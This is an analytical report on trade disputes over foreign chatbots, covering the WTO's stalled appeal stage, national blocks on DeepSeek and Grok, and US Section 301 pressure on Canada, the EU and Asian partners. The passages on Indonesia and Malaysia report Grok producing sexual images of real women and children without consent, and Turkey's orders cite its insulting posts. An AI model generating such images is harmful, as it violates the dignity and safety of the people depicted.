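The WTO's appeal stage does not function. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has had none since 2020, because the United States blocks new appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes a six-year blockade. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and in October it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

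B could still get a panel. A can object to the first request, as the United States did at the November meeting when Brazil challenged its tariffs, but A can't block a second request on its own. If B then won, A could appeal to the empty Appellate Body. The panel's report would not be binding while the appeal was pending, and B could not get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

B has a better chance if both countries have joined the interim appeal arrangement, under which arbitrators replace the Appellate Body. China and the European Union belong to it, but the United States and Russia don't. Two countries can also agree in advance not to appeal. WTO members have begun to discuss making panel reports final but haven't decided anything. The CPTPP has no appeal stage for a losing government to exploit, so B may prefer that route if both countries are members.

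B can cite a panel report in negotiations even if the report has no binding force. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone a decision on a July 2026 panel report about electric vehicles while they look for a settlement. The latest delay runs until 17 December.

Even a complete win doesn't guarantee market access. The WTO doesn't award damages for past losses, and a government that loses can offer something else or accept retaliation instead of opening its market. After Antigua won, the case continued through a review of American compliance, an arbitration over retaliation and an American move to withdraw the gambling promise, according to a casebook from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). The arbitrators valued Antigua's annual losses at $21 million, although it had claimed more than $3.4 billion.

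The United States gained more from its case against China, mainly through a 2012 deal. China agreed to admit 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, up from 20, and to give the studios a larger share of ticket sales. Chinese censors continued to review every film.

These cases are also slow compared with AI development. Antigua waited about two years for its appeal ruling, and the United States waited more than two and a half for the one on Chinese publications. B's company would probably have replaced the blocked chatbot several times before a ruling, so B would have to challenge A's rule rather than one failed test. If B needed a quicker result, it could apply trade pressure outside the WTO.

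## Blocked chatbots and trade pressure since 2025

Since 2025 several states have restricted foreign chatbots, and the United States has pressed other countries to drop digital rules that cost its companies money. A government can block a chatbot in a day, and another can threaten tariffs almost as quickly, whereas a WTO case takes years. The two kinds of conflict have barely overlapped, and there is no public sign that any government has made a formal trade complaint about the values another country requires in a chatbot's answers.

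### Six restrictions on foreign chatbots

Only Turkey's restrictions concerned what a chatbot said about politics or religion.

| Country and date | Chatbot | Ground | What the state restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy | Use of Italians' personal data, with no end date | DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy | New downloads, for about ten weeks | Downloads resumed after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
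| Turkey, July 2025 | Grok | Insults to the president, Atatürk and religious values | About 50 posts, with no end date | Grok itself stayed available |
| Turkey, September 2025 | Grok | National security and public order | Grok's account on X | X had not enforced the order when it became public |
| Indonesia, January 2026 | Grok | Sexual images made without consent | The whole chatbot, for 22 days | Access returned after a written commitment from X |
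| Malaysia, January 2026 | Grok | Obscene and non-consensual images | The whole chatbot, for 12 days | Access returned after X added safeguards |

Grok answers users publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, so a court can order the removal of individual answers. An Ankara court issued such an order on 9 July 2025, after the authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order covered about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Under Turkish law, such insults are crimes punishable by up to four years in prison (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*).

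Turkey's order formally banned illegal content, but a chatbot can comply only by changing how it talks about the president, Atatürk and religion. Turkey therefore came closer to imposing a value requirement than any other country in the table.

The September order covered Grok's entire X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* explains that the order relied on Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which is often used to block access on grounds of national security and public order. The account was still reachable from Turkey on 11 September, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. A state usually needs the platform's help to hide a single account. If X refuses, the state's main alternative is to block or slow down all of X, which would anger many more people.

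Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after users around the world had it make sexual images of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia's communications minister called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity, DW reported. Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026) and blocked Grok on 11 January when it saw no effective response. It also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*, 2026). It restored access twelve days later, after meeting with the company and confirming the new safeguards (The Star, *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)*, 2026).

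Indonesia lifted its block on Grok on 1 February (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). The ministry set conditions for Grok's return and said it could suspend the chatbot again. According to AFP, xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content. If xAI kept that promise, pressure from one government produced a localized version within weeks, although the change affected images rather than opinions.

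Malaysia's reasons were partly moral. Its regulator cited sexual images made without consent, which harm the person depicted by almost any country's standards, but it also cited "indecent" and "grossly offensive" content, and the meaning of those terms depends on local standards. Still, neither country asked Grok to take a position on any issue.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek's app had sent user data to a company linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds in the same month. None of these actions depended on the chatbot's answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan, so DeepSeek could not have avoided them by answering more freely.

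### Which home governments objected

In February 2025, China's foreign ministry objected to the measures against DeepSeek, saying that other countries should not define national security too broadly or politicize trade and technology. China did not then bring a trade case. The ministry had no reason to mention values, since the restrictions made no mention of them.

The United States appears to have made no trade complaint on behalf of Grok. Press releases from the Office of the US Trade Representative mention no dispute with Indonesia or Malaysia over the January blocks. On 19 February, less than three weeks after Grok returned to Indonesia, the office welcomed a trade deal with the country. When Britain considered action over the same images in January, Sarah Rogers of the State Department warned that the United States might respond if Britain banned X. But that ban would have blocked a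 whole social network, and her argument was about free speech rather than trade.

Washington's silence about the shorter blocks is easy to explain. They cost xAI little, ended after the company made promises it could keep, and concerned images that few politicians would defend. The Turkish orders gave stronger grounds for a complaint about speech, but they left the chatbot online, so xAI lost hardly any business.

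### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the United States a faster tool than the WTO for disputes like these. It authorizes the government to investigate a foreign practice and retaliate against it. USTR can open a case without a company's request. Its notice of a June 2026 case about German drug prices sets out the usual steps. USTR takes advice from a committee of other agencies, requests consultations with the foreign government, collects written comments and holds a hearing. It then decides whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and whether it burdens or restricts American commerce. If so, USTR can propose tariffs or other restrictions.

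The statute defines "unreasonable" broadly enough to include practices that break no trade agreement. A country could therefore face American tariffs over a values test that the WTO would accept. The tariffs also need not fall on the industry in dispute. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), the trade consultant Yan Guangpu describes this as opening a second battlefield, where tariffs over a technology dispute fall on exporters with no connection to technology.

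The Trump administration has relied on Section 301 much more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, which rested on a different law. Greer, the trade representative, announced the same day that he would open several investigations, including into discrimination against American technology companies and digital products (Regfollower). Some have moved fast. USTR opened 60 cases about forced labor on 12 March and announced tariffs on 23 July.

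The case against Brazil is the nearest precedent for a dispute about chatbot answers. USTR opened it in July 2025, alleging among other things that Brazil might be retaliating against American companies for failing to censor political speech. The United States took action on 15 July 2026. But the case also covered electronic payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and deforestation, according to USTR's *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026). It is therefore impossible to say how much the complaint about speech contributed to the result.

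### Canada's digital tax and streaming law

Canada gave way most quickly, over its digital services tax. The tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users above a threshold. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June. Canada dropped the tax two days later and the talks resumed, but in August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%.

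*Canada eases US trade tensions with streaming pullback, but questions remain* (Dress, 2026) compares that retreat with the one over streaming a year later. USTR had named Canada's Online Streaming Act as discriminatory in its 2026 trade agenda (Geist, *The Online Streaming Act in Jeopardy*, 2026). A bill in Congress would require a Section 301 investigation of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Online Streaming Act*. The Canadian government ordered a review of the streaming payments in June, then told a court on 17 July that it intended to end them altogether. The culture minister's office said the act itself would remain (The Wire Report, *Ottawa to scrap all contribution requirements for U.S. streamers*, 2026).

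Canada gained very little from the concession. Three days after the court letter, Trump imposed tariffs on Canada under Section 338 of an older trade law. The Canadian Press reported that the trade representative said Canada wouldn't "really get credit" for the change. With no deal in place after trade talks collapsed in August, Canada had less reason to keep the concession, which may explain why its culture minister was defending the payments again by November.

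### The European Union's fines

The European Union has two main laws on large online platforms. The Digital Services Act covers harmful content, advertising and transparency, and the Digital Markets Act covers competition. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers seeking data. The fine did not punish X for any opinion it had published, though American politicians called the decision censorship.

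Greer complained that the EU had not kept its promise, made in its July 2025 trade deal with the United States, to treat American digital companies fairly (Bloomberg Government, *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). A few days later USTR threatened to retaliate against European service companies (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). It named companies including Spotify, SAP and the French chatbot developer Mistral. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty". Before the end of the month the State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States for their part in what it called censorship. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law.

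The dispute grew in 2026 as the sums involved increased. Foo (2026) reports in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress urged Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into the EU's digital rules. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favoring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day and predicted a "substantial" tariff.

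That investigation had apparently not begun four months later. None of USTR's press releases up to 19 November announces it, and the title of one from late October refers to a US–EU "détente". On 25 November USTR proposed new tariffs on the EU and 13 other economies, but over excess manufacturing capacity (EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026)). The EU has so far kept both digital laws, and its governments have kept their digital taxes. In June, however, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

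### Digital promises in the Asian trade deals

Several Asian governments accepted limits on their digital rules in return for lower American tariffs. In a deal signed on 26 October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. It also agreed not to make American social media and cloud companies pay a share of their Malaysian revenue into a national fund. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

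These promises protect revenue and equal treatment, so they would do little against a value requirement that also applied to local chatbots. Malaysia blocked Grok eleven weeks after signing its deal, and nobody seems to have argued that the block violated the deal. The words "unnecessary barriers" in South Korea's promise are more useful to an American company, because a rule can be an unnecessary barrier even if it treats local and foreign companies alike.

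It isn't clear how long the deals will restrain governments. Their main attraction was relief from tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down. In April 2026, Greer was still hoping for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea (The Korea Times, 2026), and South Korea and Malaysia were among the 14 economies facing new tariffs in November. A government has less reason to honor its concessions if it may face new tariffs anyway.

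### The missing complaint about chatbot values

The United States would most likely raise a complaint in USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers, which covers 63 markets, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*. The newest edition came out on 31 March 2026. A summary by CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, lists the edition's main digital subjects as taxes, platform rules, limits on moving data and using foreign cloud services, local content quotas, and forced payments to news publishers. The summary doesn't mention rules on chatbot answers. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026) has headings for China's internet rules, films, online video and data restrictions, but none for chatbots or generative AI.

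Industry has begun to complain about AI rules, though for other reasons. In January 2026, in its comments for a separate US report on intellectual property, CCIA added a section on AI regulation and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU. USTR's 2026 barriers report lists Quebec's Bill 109, which requires streaming services to make French-language works easy to find, as a barrier to services (Stephens, in *How Did Content Discoverability Become a Third-Rail Issue for Canada-US Trade Talks?*). This is the entry closest to a value requirement. A rule that chatbots must mention a local point of view would resemble it, since both require foreign companies to add something to what they show, but ban nothing.

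In 2020, a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on Chinese censorship as an unfair trade practice. Senator John Cornyn cited the National Basketball Association, which lost access to the Chinese market over one person's political comment. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that China rejected for its answers.

Nobody has used it, probably because no American chatbot company has a Chinese business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves bar users in mainland China. The values test may be one reason they stay out, but a company that has never applied can't show that it failed. The US government also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so it would be odd for it to demand that Chinese users get access to the best American models. Film was different because the studios already earned money in China and wanted to earn more.

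The United States has nothing to complain about in Russia yet, because certification hasn't begun and the leading American companies don't serve that market. Vietnam is more revealing because its AI law, including the clause on cultural values, is already in force and American chatbots are available there. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Vietnam on 29 May, but the subject is intellectual property. American officials may take up the values clause once existing systems have to comply in 2027, or they may never notice it if Vietnam doesn't enforce it.

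China and the EU have had little reason to complain either. Foreign users can download Chinese open-weight models, and the measures that do keep Chinese chatbots out concern security and privacy. The EU mostly defends its own right to regulate, and attacking another country's right to do so would weaken that position. All these governments may also raise the subject privately, as they do with many trade problems, which would leave no public record.

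### What made a rule a target

| Measure | Money at stake | American response | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital tax | About $2 billion due in June 2025 | Broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax in two days |
| Canada's streaming payments | 5%, then 15%, of Canadian revenue | Demands in trade talks | Unresolved |
| EU fine on X | €120 million | Threats against European companies | The EU kept the law |
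| EU fine on Google | €890 million | Announced a Section 301 case | No sign that the case has opened |
| Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok | A few weeks of lost use | No public trade complaint | Access returned after promises |
| China's values test | No existing American sales | None | The test remains in force |

The clearest difference between the measures the United States fought and those it didn't is that the former cost companies money directly, through taxes, payments and fines. But the fine on X was the smallest of these and drew one of the angriest reactions, so money can't be the whole explanation. Musk's political importance and the administration's hostility to the EU's content rules probably mattered more in that case.

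A complaint is also easier to present when it names a company. Trump listed Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as victims when he announced the investigation of the EU. But Indonesia and Malaysia named Grok, which has the same owner as X, and got no such reaction. Naming a company seems to help only if the company has lost a lot of money or the US government already wants a dispute.

American officials claimed discrimination in nearly every dispute, even where the rule covered companies of any nationality. They could make this claim because most of the companies that meet the rules' thresholds are American. China's values test is harder to call discriminatory because Chinese developers must pass it too and dominate the market it governs. Russia openly discriminates by requiring that Russians control the developer, yet this has drawn no complaint, which suggests that American officials don't object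 to discrimination unless American companies lose sales.

Bargaining power affected the results more than the choice of target. The United States threatened both Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports there, and the EU, which sends about a fifth. Canada dropped its digital tax almost at once, while the EU continued to issue fines. But Canada's later experience may have made threats less effective. Canada made two concessions, faced new tariffs after each, and then hardened its position on streaming.
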